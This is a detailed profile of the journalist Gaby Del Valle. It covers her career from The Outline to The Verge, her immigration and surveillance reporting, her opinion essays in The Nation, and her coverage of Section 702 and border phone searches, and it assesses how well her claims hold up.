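# Gaby Del Valle: from immigration reporting to The Verge's policy desk

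## Her career up to The Verge's policy desk

Gaby Del Valle is an American journalist who writes about immigration, surveillance and the far right. According to The Verge's author page *Gaby Del Valle*, she is a policy reporter at the technology news site and covers privacy, the Department of Homeland Security and the "tech-right", a loose name for people in the technology industry who back right-wing politics. Her first book, *Blood and Soil*, is due from Bloomsbury in 2027. According to Political Research Associates' profile *Gaby Del Valle*, it is a history of the early conservation movement and its leaders' entanglement with eugenics and hostility to immigrants.

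She came to The Verge, a technology site, from immigration reporting, and most of the government bodies she has covered before and since belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its two main immigration enforcement agencies are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports immigrants, mostly inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices borders, ports and airports. CBP includes the Border Patrol, whose agents watch the land between official crossings. The immigration courts, however, belong to the Justice Department, and the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which runs shelters for children who arrive alone, belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services.

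People often confuse ICE with CBP. In The Objective's *Q&A*, an interview from autumn 2020 or soon after, Del Valle recalled that the family separations of 2018 prompted calls to abolish ICE, although CBP was the agency taking the children.

### From The Outline to Vice News

Her first known staff job was at The Outline, an online magazine, where she covered "power", according to a short biography on Newsletterly's *BORDER/LINES* page. She was writing for it by 2017, the year she gives for her Outline article on news outlets that reprinted ICE press releases. She was therefore writing about immigration before any employer put it in her job title.

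After The Outline, she went freelance. Her undated biography at Rewire News Group, a news site that mainly covers reproductive rights, describes her as a freelance reporter "focusing on immigration and feminist issues" and a former staff writer at The Outline. The articles beneath it cover New York's 2018 Democratic primaries, including the race in the 14th congressional district and Cynthia Nixon's campaign for governor. New York held those primaries in June and September, so she was freelance for at least part of that year.

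It probably didn't last long, since by mid-October 2018 she was publishing at Vox, in its consumer culture section, The Goods. Her subjects there were labor, wealth and multilevel marketing companies (whose sellers earn money from both their own sales and the people they recruit to sell under them), but not immigration.

Del Valle's *Multilevel marketing companies say they can make you rich*, published by Vox on October 15, 2018, compared the industry's promises with what seven sellers had really earned. It opens with a Facebook message from a high school acquaintance who thought Del Valle would be perfect for selling body wraps and weight-loss products. The article drew on a new study that put most sellers' earnings below 70 cents an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. This consumer story is among the furthest of her career from immigration, but she had also checked an institution's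 account of itself against the figures in her work on the ICE press releases.

Vice News then hired her as an immigration reporter. The Breakthrough Institute's profile *Gaby Del Valle*, written while she was at Vice News, places Vox and The Outline earlier in her career, and The Objective lists the three outlets in the same order. The dates are less certain. She started at Vice News after October 2018 and had left by the time of her interview in The Objective, which introduces her as a freelance reporter. She may have left much earlier. In February 2020 she tried to attend an immigration court hearing for a Verge feature, which would fit with her already freelancing, though people do begin freelance pieces before they leave a job.

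### BORDER/LINES

During these years Del Valle also started a newsletter, BORDER/LINES, with Felipe De La Hoz, another immigration reporter. He had joked on Twitter about whether to start one, and she texted him that she had been thinking of the same thing. They planned it at a chess table in Washington Square Park in New York.

Del Valle and De La Hoz wanted to reach both people who worked on immigration for a living and people who cared about it but did not follow the news every day. A lawyer or beat reporter doesn't need a paragraph explaining what asylum is, but an interested outsider is lost without it. They dealt with this mostly by being thorough. Every Friday morning, subscribers received a full breakdown of the week's most important story, with its history, legal precedents, analysis and some predictions, followed by smaller stories that most of the press had missed and a look at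 the week ahead. An issue ran to about 3,000 words, and Del Valle told The Objective that she never expected anyone to read all of it. She assumed that people skimmed and learned something, and she thought that was enough.

The 160th edition, dated October 11, 2023, for example, covered two decisions by the Biden administration. It had just offered Venezuelans in the United States a new round of temporary protected status, which shields people from deportation while their home country is unsafe, and it was also resuming deportations to Venezuela. Reporting either decision without the other gives a misleading picture of the policy, and a weekly digest is a good place to put them side by side.

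*BORDER/LINES* appears to have started in the second half of 2019. The newsletter was close to its 50th issue when Del Valle spoke to The Objective, shortly after September 8, 2020. When the two founders later told readers that they were stepping back, in a note listed on Reletter's page for the newsletter, they wrote that they had started "some four years ago". The newsletter was weekly at first, but after the first 50 or so issues it slowed to roughly two issues every three weeks, with about 110 more appearing over the next three years.

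The newsletter paused in late 2023, after its October 11 edition. The founders meant the break to be temporary, and they returned around the November 2024 presidential election under the heading "We're back (not a moment too soon)". The revival seems to have been brief. The last issue listed on Reletter, whose title refers to the immigration "vibe shift", is dated November 19, 2024, and Newsletterly lists the newsletter as inactive. At some point it had hundreds of paying subscribers.

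### Video hearings in immigration court

The Verge published Del Valle years before it hired her. On September 8, 2020, it ran *Waiting to Be Thrown Out*, her long feature on immigration courts that hear cases by video link. She told the story through an asylum seeker from Cameroon, whom she called Samuel to protect his family.

Samuel came from Cameroon's English-speaking minority, and the country's security forces had jailed him twice. In January 2019 he fled to Ghana, hoping to study or find a job there, and left only when he could not get legal status. He flew to South America, walked for a week through the jungle between Colombia and Panama, and waited two months in Tijuana before he could cross into California. The U.S. government then held him for six months, four of them at Winn Correctional Center, a former state prison in rural Louisiana that a private company, LaSalle Corrections,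 ran for ICE.

Samuel's hearing took place at Winn, in a bare cinder block room with a table, some plastic chairs and a television. His lawyer, Sarah Owings, sat with him. The judge and the ICE attorney arguing for his deportation were in San Diego, more than 1,600 miles away. The government had moved the case there from a judge in New Mexico just before the filing deadline, without telling Owings. The picture and sound sometimes lagged, and at times someone had to adjust the camera before Samuel could tell whether he was answering the judge or the ICE attorney.

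Samuel won his case in two stages. In February 2020 the judge granted him "withholding of removal", a lesser protection under which the government issues a deportation order but does not carry it out. He could not get asylum then because the Trump administration had barred it for migrants who had passed through another country on the way, and he had passed through a dozen. A federal appeals court later decided that the rule did not cover people who were already waiting at the border when it took effect, and in June the same judge granted him full asylum.

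Del Valle's argument about the technology goes roughly like this:

- People fighting deportation have no right to a free lawyer, so they depend on finding one whom they can afford or who will work for nothing.
- Such lawyers are scarce in the countryside. One study she cites found that 14 percent of detained immigrants nationwide had a lawyer, and only one in ten of those in small cities.
- If the judge can appear on a screen, a detention center no longer needs a court nearby. ICE can take over a half-empty rural prison where beds are cheap and local officials want the jobs.
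- Detained cases move faster than others. The further the government can extend detention, the more people it can deport quickly, most of them with nobody to argue for them.

By 2019, immigration courts routinely held hearings by video. They held more than 95,000 that year using Cisco's Webex, which many companies use for meetings. Judges in New York City heard the cases of people in Natchez, Mississippi.

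She also reported on the economics of detention at Winn. The day rate there went from $24.39 for a state prisoner to around $70 for an ICE detainee, and wages rose from $10 an hour to $18.50. The parish had lost much of its timber work, and the sheriff spoke of an opportunity. The ICE field office responsible for Louisiana had nearly stopped releasing people while they waited, paroling 75 percent of detainees in 2016 and none in 2019.

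Immigration hearings are normally open to the public, and Del Valle asked both LaSalle and ICE to let her watch the hearing with Samuel at Winn. The warden refused. An ICE spokesman told her that she could attend in San Diego, where the judge would be, but not at Winn, because the room there was not technically a courtroom. Nobody could tell her what the room was. She told The Objective that she reported the story without going to Louisiana, and her account of the hearing relies on Samuel and Owings.

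Samuel's case is an odd choice of evidence that video hearings harm people. Owings thought the hearing was one of the better ones she had been through, and her client got to stay. Del Valle acknowledges that he was lucky, since Owings had represented three people at Winn and won only for him. The evidence about video itself comes from Ingrid Eagly, a UCLA law professor who carried out the first comprehensive study of video in immigration courts. Eagly told Del Valle that people whose hearings are by video engage less with the process and are less able to assert their rights. But people who appear by video are often also far from a lawyer, and the figures in the feature cannot separate the two disadvantages. Del Valle's central claim still holds, because it is about how video lets ICE detain people in remote places, and a perfect connection would make a remote prison more useful to the agency.

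### The Arizona borderlands

In *The Most Surveilled Place in America*, which The Verge published in 2022, Del Valle turned from covering ICE and detention to covering CBP and the border. The feature is set in the Sonoran Desert in southern Arizona, where at least 100 migrants die every year. In an excerpt that Longreads reprinted, she writes that most of the deaths happen on the lands of the Tohono O'odham Nation. CBP responded by putting up surveillance towers on the reservation, with cameras and often radar to detect people on foot, but people kept crossing and dying.

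In the passage, Del Valle writes as much about rescuers as about machines. Volunteers leave water on the trails, search for the missing, and try to identify the remains they find. Federal agents have arrested members of one volunteer group, No More Deaths, for leaving water in the desert, and two O'odham women went to a medium-security prison after protesting against wall construction on their ancestral land. Del Valle objects that the government uses its power against people who might keep migrants alive.

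In November 2021 CBP gave her a tour of its Tucson sector, where she saw some of the equipment in use. She described the visit in *Surveillance has a body count*, an article for The Verge of March 20, 2024. She watched the agency follow 11 migrants with a Predator drone and saw the camera feeds that agents monitor from an air-conditioned office. Afterwards, as she walked in a national monument with a local environmental activist, a Border Patrol agent drove up and told them he had spotted them on a camera. Given the date and place, she was probably reporting for the Arizona feature.

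Officials and researchers disagree about what the towers do. CBP has called them "a partner that never sleeps", as The American Prospect (2025) reported, and an agent in Nogales told Coda Story that the technology was like having an extra person on the ground. Both parties support it, according to Axios' *San Diego's "virtual border wall"*, although a federal watchdog criticized its effectiveness and the quality of its data in 2017. Critics cite a peer-reviewed 2019 study in which researchers from the University of Arizona and Earlham College found a "significant correlation" between the locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and recovered human remains. They concluded that surveillance had pushed people onto more dangerous routes, where they were at greater risk of heatstroke and dehydration. CBP blames the deaths on summer heat, rough terrain and smugglers who abandon their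 clients. The correlation could run either way, since by Del Valle's own account CBP put towers on the reservation because people were dying there. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. A volunteer searcher told Coda Story about a man who saw the towers and went deeper into the desert to avoid them, and the Border Patrol's 1994 strategy was to force crossings onto "more hostile terrain". The agents' praise is also consistent with the study, because people have more reason to avoid towers that are good at spotting them.

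The feature brought her the main professional recognition of her career so far. On April 28, 2023, the University of Michigan's Wallace House named her a finalist for the Livingston Award in national reporting (*Announcing the 2023 Livingston Award Finalists*, 2023). The awards go to journalists under 35, and that year's judges chose their finalists from more than 450 entries, with 20 in the national category. Caitlin Dickerson of The Atlantic won the national award for "We Need to Take Away Children", an investigation of the family separation policy (Wallace House, *Announcing the 2023 Livingston Award Winners*, 2023).

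### Joining the staff

The finalists' list has "The Verge" beside Del Valle's name because the work appeared there, and it would have done the same for a freelancer. The first good sign of a staff job comes in March 2024. On March 13 the House of Representatives passed a bill to force the sale of TikTok or ban it, and within about a week Del Valle had written a short post about Jeff Jackson, a congressman popular on the app who was apologizing there for his vote. The post is on The Verge's *TikTok* page, among similar items by the site's regular reporters. Short posts on the day's news usually come from staff, since freelancers tend to sell features. Her article on border deaths followed on March 20. In April she posted about a warrantless surveillance law and Pakistan's block on X, and by July 2024 her biography at The Verge called her a policy reporter.

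So she joined no later than mid-March 2024. The earliest she could have joined is harder to establish, because the last firm evidence of her freelancing is the 2020 interview. The best guess is a date close to March 2024. BORDER/LINES had paused a few months before, as might be expected if she was about to start a full-time job, but the pause alone is weak evidence.

She has also written for The Nation while on staff at The Verge. In December 2025, The Verge listed her as the reporter on its policy team, alongside a senior policy reporter and a senior AI reporter. She was still writing for the site in June 2026.

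## What she has argued about immigration and how to report on it

Del Valle explained her views on reporting mainly in her 2020 interview with The Objective. She set out her views on policy in ten articles published in The Nation between October 2022 and April 2025. She thinks reporters trust the immigration agencies too readily, and that Democrats concede too much to people who want less immigration. In both cases, she objects that people have accepted a description of immigrants they should have checked.

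### Press releases as news

In *The media is spreading immigration propaganda* (The Outline, May 1, 2017), Del Valle compared news stories with the ICE press releases they came from and found that some passages matched almost word for word. Her main example was a five-day operation in southeast Texas that April. ICE announced 95 arrests and said that 82 of the people had earlier convictions. It listed crimes from homicide to illegal entry without saying how many people had committed each, and chose five immigrants to describe. Houston outlets repeated much of this. Del Valle asked ICE's press office for a breakdown and received it an hour later. Of the 82 convictions, 20 were for driving under the influence and 15 for drug possession.

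She doesn't account for the other 47 convictions, some of which may have been serious, so the figures don't show that the Texas group was harmless. Still, a reporter could have gotten these numbers by asking. Her national figures are stronger. Of 675 immigrants detained in early February 2017, just over half had either no criminal record (177) or only traffic offenses, mostly drunk driving (168). In the 2020 interview she said that, in general, the data shows "traffic offenses", which is a broader claim than her own figures support.

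ZNetwork (2017) credited her with spotting the copying and added the example of KFOR, a television station whose story reproduced a typo from the ICE release. The releases could also be wrong. ICE announced 33 arrests in Portland and then admitted to four, according to the Portland Mercury (2017), and it announced another 33 in Seattle when there had been one.

Del Valle argues that reporters treat law enforcement as an authority, when it is an institution with its own interests and biases. She told The Objective that ICE and CBP officials like to say they only enforce the law and that Congress can change it. But at that point Congress had not passed any immigration bills under Trump, and the changes had come from executive orders and policy memos.

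She suggested a modest remedy on the radio program On the Media in February 2018, while on staff at The Outline. She said a reporter should ask the regional ICE office for a list of the offenses and call a local immigrant organization. Knowing when the offenses happened also helps, because lawyers had told her of clients whom ICE arrested over crimes up to 20 years old. She said the problem went back to Obama and even Bush, and she blamed much of it on understaffed newsrooms. Understaffing is probably a better explanation than deference alone. The Washington Post, one of the papers she criticized for repeating a release, had also reported the national figures she used against ICE.

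### Mistakes that sympathetic readers make

Del Valle was also impatient with the agencies' critics for getting things wrong. They blamed ICE for the 2018 family separations, and they were still talking about "kids in cages" in 2020, when the government had all but closed the border to asylum seekers. By then it was putting children who arrived alone in hotels, testing them for COVID and sending them back to their own countries. People campaigning against the cages were opposing a practice that had mostly stopped and missing what had replaced it. She thought the symbol of caged children suited the right, the left and liberals alike.

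People online claimed that the furniture retailer Wayfair supplied beds to ICE camps at the border, and some then used this to say that it trafficked children with ICE. By Del Valle's account, CBP processed the children and sent them to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, whose shelters Wayfair had a contract to furnish. The contract was still worth reporting on, since she considered the shelters "basically child prisons", but it had nothing to do with ICE or trafficking.

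Del Valle admitted that she, too, remembers things in shorthand. She also blamed social media for rewarding posts that shock, and praised The Guardian for putting a banner on old articles that shows their age. Mediaite's *Trump Administration Reportedly 'Gaming Google' With Old Arrest Reports* describes a later Guardian investigation that found years-old ICE press releases, some from 2008, on the first page of Google results, where they looked like news of fresh arrests.

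### "Through no fault of their own"

Some of the assumptions she wanted reporters to question came from people trying to help immigrants. Her example was the phrase "through no fault of their own", which politicians and journalists used about the Dreamers, immigrants whose parents brought them to the United States as children without legal status. Del Valle thought the phrase implied that the parents were at fault and must therefore be criminals.

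Del Valle argues that by using the phrase, journalists had adopted a campaign line and, with it, a judgment about people who were not in the story. The phrase is true of the children, and it makes sense for someone asking Congress to protect them to use it, but a reporter doesn't have to win the vote.

She had the same objection to the idea that everyone dreams of moving to America. Her own family did not come under duress, she said, and Samuel, the Cameroonian in her feature on video hearings, had tried to settle in Ghana first. She thought even one sentence acknowledging this would help. She also doubted that the "Latino vote" exists, since it means treating very different people as a bloc.

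### Speed and pictures

Del Valle told The Objective about a reporting trip to a migrant shelter in San Antonio. The city let her in on the condition that she take no pictures inside, though she could photograph people outside if they agreed. She asked at least 15 people, and all refused. Her editors seemed fine with this until she was back in New York, when they asked why she had no picture and told her that "a real journalist should press harder". In the interview, she said that journalists protect anonymous sources in the White House and could do the same for a frightened migrant.

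This is her account alone, and she names neither the editors nor the outlet. The ban on pictures is believable. Mother Jones' *Trump Dumped Thousands of Immigrants in San Antonio* (2019) describes a migrant center in a former sandwich shop in the city, with a notice by the door forbidding photos and video. It may not be the shelter she visited.

Her other example is from Mississippi, where ICE arrested 680 people on August 7, 2019, according to the Jackson Free Press. Del Valle spent about five days in one of the affected communities, mostly around a church that was collecting donations for the families. People were wary of her on the first day. By the third she was joining them on trips to Walmart, and on the last she went to a child's birthday party. While she was there, a woman gave a television interview about the raids and sobbed after the reporter left. The next day there was a "No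 Press" sign on the door, but the church let Del Valle stay.

She thinks she could stay because she had tried to understand why people might not want her there. Having five days must have helped too, and she knows that few reporters get that long. She said she hated "scoop culture" and was trying to write only features. A reporter who goes to the birthday parties may find it harder to print something the hosts would dislike, a drawback she didn't discuss in the interview.

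### Electronic monitoring

In October 2022, Del Valle wrote about what happens to asylum seekers after the government lets them in. The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* covers Alternatives to Detention, the ICE program that tracks people while their cases go through immigration court. At least 316,700 people were in the program. Most (255,602) used SmartLINK, a phone app through which they sent selfies on set days to prove where they were, and nearly 41,000 wore ankle monitors.

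Del Valle accepts that monitoring is better than detention, but she objects that ICE used it in addition to detention. The agency held an average of 21,928 people a day in the 2004 fiscal year, when it introduced its first monitoring program. By 2015 it was holding more than 28,000 a day and also monitoring over 30,000 people a year. The Biden years fit this pattern less well, because her article also says that Biden had reduced the number of people in detention.

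In a 2021 survey published by the Benjamin Cardozo School of Law, 90 percent of respondents said their ankle monitors had harmed their physical health, and 20 percent had received electric shocks. Because immigration cases are civil, not criminal, the only purpose of monitoring is to get people to their hearings, and Del Valle argues that lawyers would do that better. She cites an American Immigration Council study that found that 96 percent of non-detained immigrants with lawyers attended every hearing between 2008 and 2018. She wanted Biden to fund public defenders for the immigration courts.

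The figure would probably be lower than 96 percent if everyone had a lawyer, because people who find a lawyer and keep one are likely to be those with good cases who meant to turn up anyway.

Supporters of stricter enforcement begin with what the law requires. Simon Hankinson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a House subcommittee in *Leveraging Technology to Strengthen Immigration Enforcement* (2025) that DHS must generally detain people who arrive illegally until their cases are over. In *"Alternatives to Detention" for Illegal Aliens* (2023), he called monitoring effective if it is mandatory for the entire process.

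The length of the process matters because people are most likely to disappear just after they lose their case. Jon Feere, a former ICE chief of staff now at the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration, says he found at ICE that 80 to 90 percent of people on monitoring eventually abscond. This is compatible with the 96 percent figure, because someone can attend every hearing, receive a deportation order and then vanish. A good attendance record does little to help the official who has to carry out that order. I would not put much weight on Feere's exact number, but Del Valle's article has no answer to the problem he describes.

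The two sides also disagree about cost. Del Valle reports that officials told Reuters house arrest would cost $6 to $8 a day, against $142 for detention. But Andrew Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, in *Biden Wants More Money for Costly and Ineffective 'Alternatives to Detention'* (2022), put the average cost per person at $9,167 for monitoring and $6,080 for detention. Both comparisons can be right, because cases outside detention last longer. At $142 a day, $6,080 pays for about six weeks of detention, while at $8 a day, $9,167 pays for more than three years of monitoring.

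The enforcement side doesn't have room to detain everyone with a pending case. The Center's own *Should Congress Continue Funding ICE's Alternatives to Detention?* cites 1.6 million people with pending cases who were not in detention in early 2020. No plausible number of beds would hold them, so the practical options for most are monitoring, legal help or a court date sent by mail.

### Biden and the Democrats

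In *On Immigration, Biden Made His Own Bed* (2024), Del Valle blamed Biden for much of the Democrats' trouble over immigration. She argued that he had tried to appease Republicans who would call the border a crisis whatever he did. He repeatedly extended Title 42, the public health order that Trump had used to shut down asylum at the border, which she thought made the eventual backlog worse. When Texas began busing migrants to Democratic cities in 2022, the White House left the cities to cope. She wanted an office within DHS, which Biden could have set up without Congress, to match new arrivals with places that had housing and support. She warned that his approach might lose him the election.

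Democrats did lose, but others draw the opposite lesson. According to *How Biden Ignored Warnings and Lost Americans' Faith in Immigration* (2025), Biden's team underestimated how many people would come and wrongly believed that tougher enforcement would alienate Latino and progressive voters. Many voters, Latinos among them, then gave immigration as a reason for backing Trump. Democracy Journal's *The Democrats and Immigration* likewise calls Kamala Harris's turn to border security "too little, too late".

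Del Valle's account of what happened in Congress is well supported. Democrats negotiated a border bill for months, conceding more and more to conservatives, and Republicans then blocked it because Trump asked them to. But this does not show that voters would have rewarded Biden for conceding less.

*How Immigration Became a Lightning Rod in American Politics* (2024) is her fullest account of why opinion changed. It follows John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor and conservationist who founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform in 1979 and helped to start or fund several allied groups, including the Center for Immigration Studies. Tanton's groups lost their early fights in Congress, so he turned to local campaigns. Courts blocked many of the resulting measures, including California's Proposition 187, which would have barred undocumented immigrants from public schools, but the campaigns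 still brought in supporters. In 2007, when the Senate took up a bill to give many undocumented immigrants legal status, these supporters sent so many faxes that congressional offices ran out of paper. The bill failed, although most Americans favored citizenship for people who met certain conditions.

This is a convincing history of how a small network learned to stop legislation. It explains less about 2024, when a poll found that 55 percent of adults wanted less immigration, the first majority to want that in more than 20 years. The groups had been campaigning all that time, so something else must have changed, and an obvious candidate is the number of people arriving.

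In *Democrats Are Helping Trump Carry Out His Nativist Agenda* (2025), published two weeks into Trump's second term, Del Valle attacked the 12 Democratic senators and dozens of House members who had voted for the Laken Riley Act. The act requires the detention of immigrants charged with offenses such as theft, even before any conviction. She traced the vote to a habit of sorting immigrants into good and bad, which she also found in Bill Clinton's 1996 immigration law and Obama's slogan "felons, not families". She had earlier objected to the phrase "through no fault of their own" for the same reason.

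She also predicted that DHS would fill its detention centers and then turn to ankle monitors. By July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) was reporting on the controversy over the expanded use of ankle monitors, and the researcher Austin Kocher described the order behind it in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*.

### Trump and the old laws

*Trump Has Created a Legal Nightmare* (2025), Del Valle's last article on The Nation's list, is about the Trump administration's use of two old laws. The administration was using a 1952 law that lets the secretary of state declare someone deportable on foreign policy grounds to arrest foreign students who had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. It had also sent Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century law that earlier presidents had invoked only in wartime. Del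 Valle calls the arrests abductions and says there was little evidence against those targeted.

But she spends as much of the article on older practices. Plainclothes arrests were already routine, and ICE had relied on loose gang databases for over a decade. She concludes that replacing the president won't be enough and that the laws have to change. In 2020 she was irritated by officials who told Congress to change the law if it didn't like what they did. By 2025 she nearly agreed with them, after seeing how much a president could do with statutes that nobody had repealed.

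### Can she argue and report?

Del Valle was already covering DHS for The Verge when she wrote that article. In The Nation, she had described Trump's aides as an "army of nativists" with a white nationalist agenda. A reader who wants stricter enforcement could fairly wonder whether she would report a finding that made ICE look good. Officials might wonder too, and she needs their cooperation. ICE sent her the Texas figures, and CBP gave her a tour of its Tucson sector.

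When The Objective asked Del Valle about objectivity, she said that a journalist's job is to challenge assumptions, including well-meant ones, and that she tries to challenge her own. Before publishing her feature on the Louisiana prison, she had eight friends read the draft to see whether she sounded like a New Yorker sneering at the locals. She also said that hardly anyone outside the media looks at bylines. If so, few readers will connect her essays with her reporting, although press officers surely will.

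Her approach is defensible as long as readers can check her facts, and mostly they can. She got one wrong in the February 2025 article, which says that electronic monitoring tracked "more than 180,000 people" at its peak. She had reported 316,700 herself in 2022, and the count had passed 376,000 by that December, according to *Immigration Detention Abolition and the Violence of Digital Cages*, a law review article. Bias probably doesn't explain the mistake, since it cuts the scale of the monitoring she was criticizing by about half.

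### *Blood and Soil*

Tanton came to the issue of immigration through conservation, convinced that a growing population would ruin the land. Del Valle's book, *Blood and Soil: Nationalists, Naturalists, and the Fight to Dominate the Great American Outdoors*, is about the conservation movement's early leaders. "Blood and soil" was a Nazi slogan. She had already written about environmental radicals of the left and right in *The War on Ecoterror*, an essay for The Drift in November 2023.

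Historians have written about parts of this subject. *Vanishing America*, according to an account on Rorotoko, examines how conservationists between the mid-19th and mid-20th centuries came to link saving the wilderness with preserving a white race. One of them was Madison Grant, a wilderness advocate and prominent eugenicist who also wanted to restrict immigration. The bookseller Massive Bookshop lists the hardcover of *Blood and Soil* for March 2, 2027, at $30.

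## What she covers at The Verge, including government use of AI

Del Valle's biographies describe her beat differently. In July 2024, The Verge gave no current beat but listed her "past work" as immigration politics, border surveillance technologies and the rise of the New Right, a loose name for the nationalist wing of American conservatism. Her undated biography at The Nation lists surveillance, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the far right. Her 2026 author page lists privacy, DHS and the "tech-right", but the byline on one of her June 2026 articles lists surveillance instead of privacy.

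Del Valle published ten full articles at The Verge between May 13 and June 11, 2026. Five were about immigration and DHS, three were about warrantless surveillance or phone searches, and two were about AI, though neither covered the government's use of it. This is a small sample, but older pages of her archive have a similar mix. One page, from around March 2025, has eight items, including one about AI. Another, covering mid-2025 to early 2026, also has eight, including one about AI and one about the data company Palantir. Her short posts cover a wider range of topics, including Matt Gaetz's withdrawal as a nominee for attorney general and the income of the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes.

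Two of her immigration articles cover legal immigration. *Trump is waging a silent war on legal immigration* (Del Valle, 2026) draws on a report by David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and an interview with him. Bier found that Trump had cut legal immigration more than illegal immigration, partly because unauthorized migration had already fallen by over 80 percent in Biden's last year. The United States was admitting 132,000 fewer people a month. On June 2, Del Valle covered a DHS memo that seemed to require most green card applicants to leave the country and apply from abroad. More than 600,000 people had applied from inside the United States in the 2023 fiscal year. With visas suspended for 75 countries, some of those who left might not have been able to return. A week after announcing the change, DHS told The New York Times that it would not apply to everyone.

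### Section 702 and "going dark"

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification setting out the procedures, and a special court approves it for up to a year. The agencies then direct phone and internet companies to hand over their targets' communications. There were about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The collected data includes messages between targets and Americans, and the FBI and other agencies can search it for Americans' messages without a warrant.

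Del Valle covered Congress's attempts to renew the law in 2026. Congress extended it in April, first for ten days and then for 45, to allow time to negotiate reforms. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a three-year renewal. Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a businessman without a security clearance, as acting director of national intelligence. On June 11 the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension, and Del Valle published *A warrantless wiretap law is about to expire* (2026) the same day.

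Supporters of the law said a lapse would leave the agencies "going dark". Senator Tom Cotton stressed the need to renew it before the World Cup, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said even a brief lapse would be disastrous. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the law (Michigan Public, 2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said losing these powers would increase the risk to American forces.

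Del Valle answered that the court had renewed the certification in March, so collection could continue into 2027 whatever Congress did. Companies also couldn't use the lapse as an excuse to stop cooperating. Andrea Sawka Fiegl of Common Cause, a group that wants the law reformed, said on a press call that companies that refused would face fines starting at $250,000 a day. She called the "going dark" warning a tactic to pressure Congress into giving up its chance to negotiate. The Brennan Center, which also wants reform, makes the same legal argument and adds that the court could order a company to comply immediately. Del Valle had made the argument in a short post in April 2024, when the law was about to expire under Biden and the court's approval ran to April 2025.

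She was right about this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), written ten days after the lapse, explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. Companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits.

However, she gets the precedent wrong. She writes that Yahoo refused a Section 702 request during a lapse in 2008 and lost in court, but the 2008 ruling concerned the Protect America Act, an earlier law that Section 702 replaced. The ruling still supports her argument, because both laws had similar wording about directives that outlast them. She also describes "backdoor searches" as picking a foreign target to read the messages of an American contact. That is closer to "reverse targeting", which Section 702 prohibited. A backdoor search usually means looking for an American in messages the government has already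 collected, and reformers want to require a warrant for that search.

Her argument also holds only until March 17, 2027. The law lapsed on June 12, but collection can continue until then. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly do that for hundreds of thousands of people. Cotton and Johnson were wrong about June, but a similar warning about next spring would be much more reasonable. Cotton seems to have been planning for a gap already. On June 6, he and Senator Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify targets they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to cover them.

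Congress had still not restored the law in early December, though the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director had asked it to in November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also want a renewal before the new Congress arrives. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to put the renewal in the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on November 12 to oppose the plan, and the matter was still unsettled on November 18.

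The warrant dispute is also still open. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of the law can cite the drop as evidence that the FBI's internal approval rules work. But fewer searches also mean a warrant requirement would burden the FBI much less now than in 2022.

For her two June articles, Del Valle heard directly from reformers on press calls, while she relied on a post on X and remarks to other reporters for Cotton's and Johnson's views. This did little harm to her coverage of the legal question, because the reformers had the law right, but it left her with less to say about what the agencies would lose once the certification ran out.

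### Phone searches at the airport

On June 5 Del Valle published *What happens when your phone is confiscated at the airport*, about a lawsuit by Janette Zahia Corcelius, a labor organizer from Minnesota and a US citizen. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agents stopped Corcelius at Minneapolis-St. Paul airport in late April, when she came home from three weeks in Europe. According to her complaint, they searched her luggage twice and took political literature she had bought abroad. She called her lawyer and handed the phone to the CBP manager on duty so the two could talk. CBP then told her it was keeping the phone, and she still did not have it when the article came out.

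CBP searches phones in two ways. In a basic search, an officer puts the phone in airplane mode and looks through it. In an advanced, or forensic, search, officers connect it to another device that can search and copy its contents. If a citizen refuses to cooperate, CBP must still let them into the country, but it may keep the phone and search it if agents manage to unlock it. Agents may use tools from companies such as the Israeli firm Cellebrite. Those tools don't always work. In July 2024 The Verge described leaked documents showing that Cellebrite could not unlock many iPhones running then-recent software.

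The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil rights group, sued DHS on Corcelius's behalf, arguing that taking the phone violated CBP's own rules and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. According to the complaint, agents may take property only if they have reasonable cause to believe someone has broken a law that CBP or ICE enforces, or if there is a "national security concern". Del Valle spends much of the article on that exception. Trump had designated "Antifa" a terrorist organization, and officials had called opponents of the ICE raids in Minneapolis terrorists. Corcelius had opposed the raids. Her lawyer, John Fossum, told Del Valle that labels like these give the government powers it would not otherwise have inside the country.

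The group also claims that CBP is searching activists' devices systematically. The article supports this with a few cases, including people whose phones CBP seized after they delivered aid to Cuba. Del Valle reports that CBP searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, 32 percent more than in 2023. But the figures don't count activists separately, and some of the increase may have come before Trump returned to office.

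CBP did not respond to The Verge before publication, and it appears not to have commented publicly on Corcelius's case since. Other travelers have sued over similar seizures. Reason's *Border agents nabbed their phones. These two Floridians are fighting back* (2026) covers two of them, a former assistant state attorney and an immigrant rights activist.

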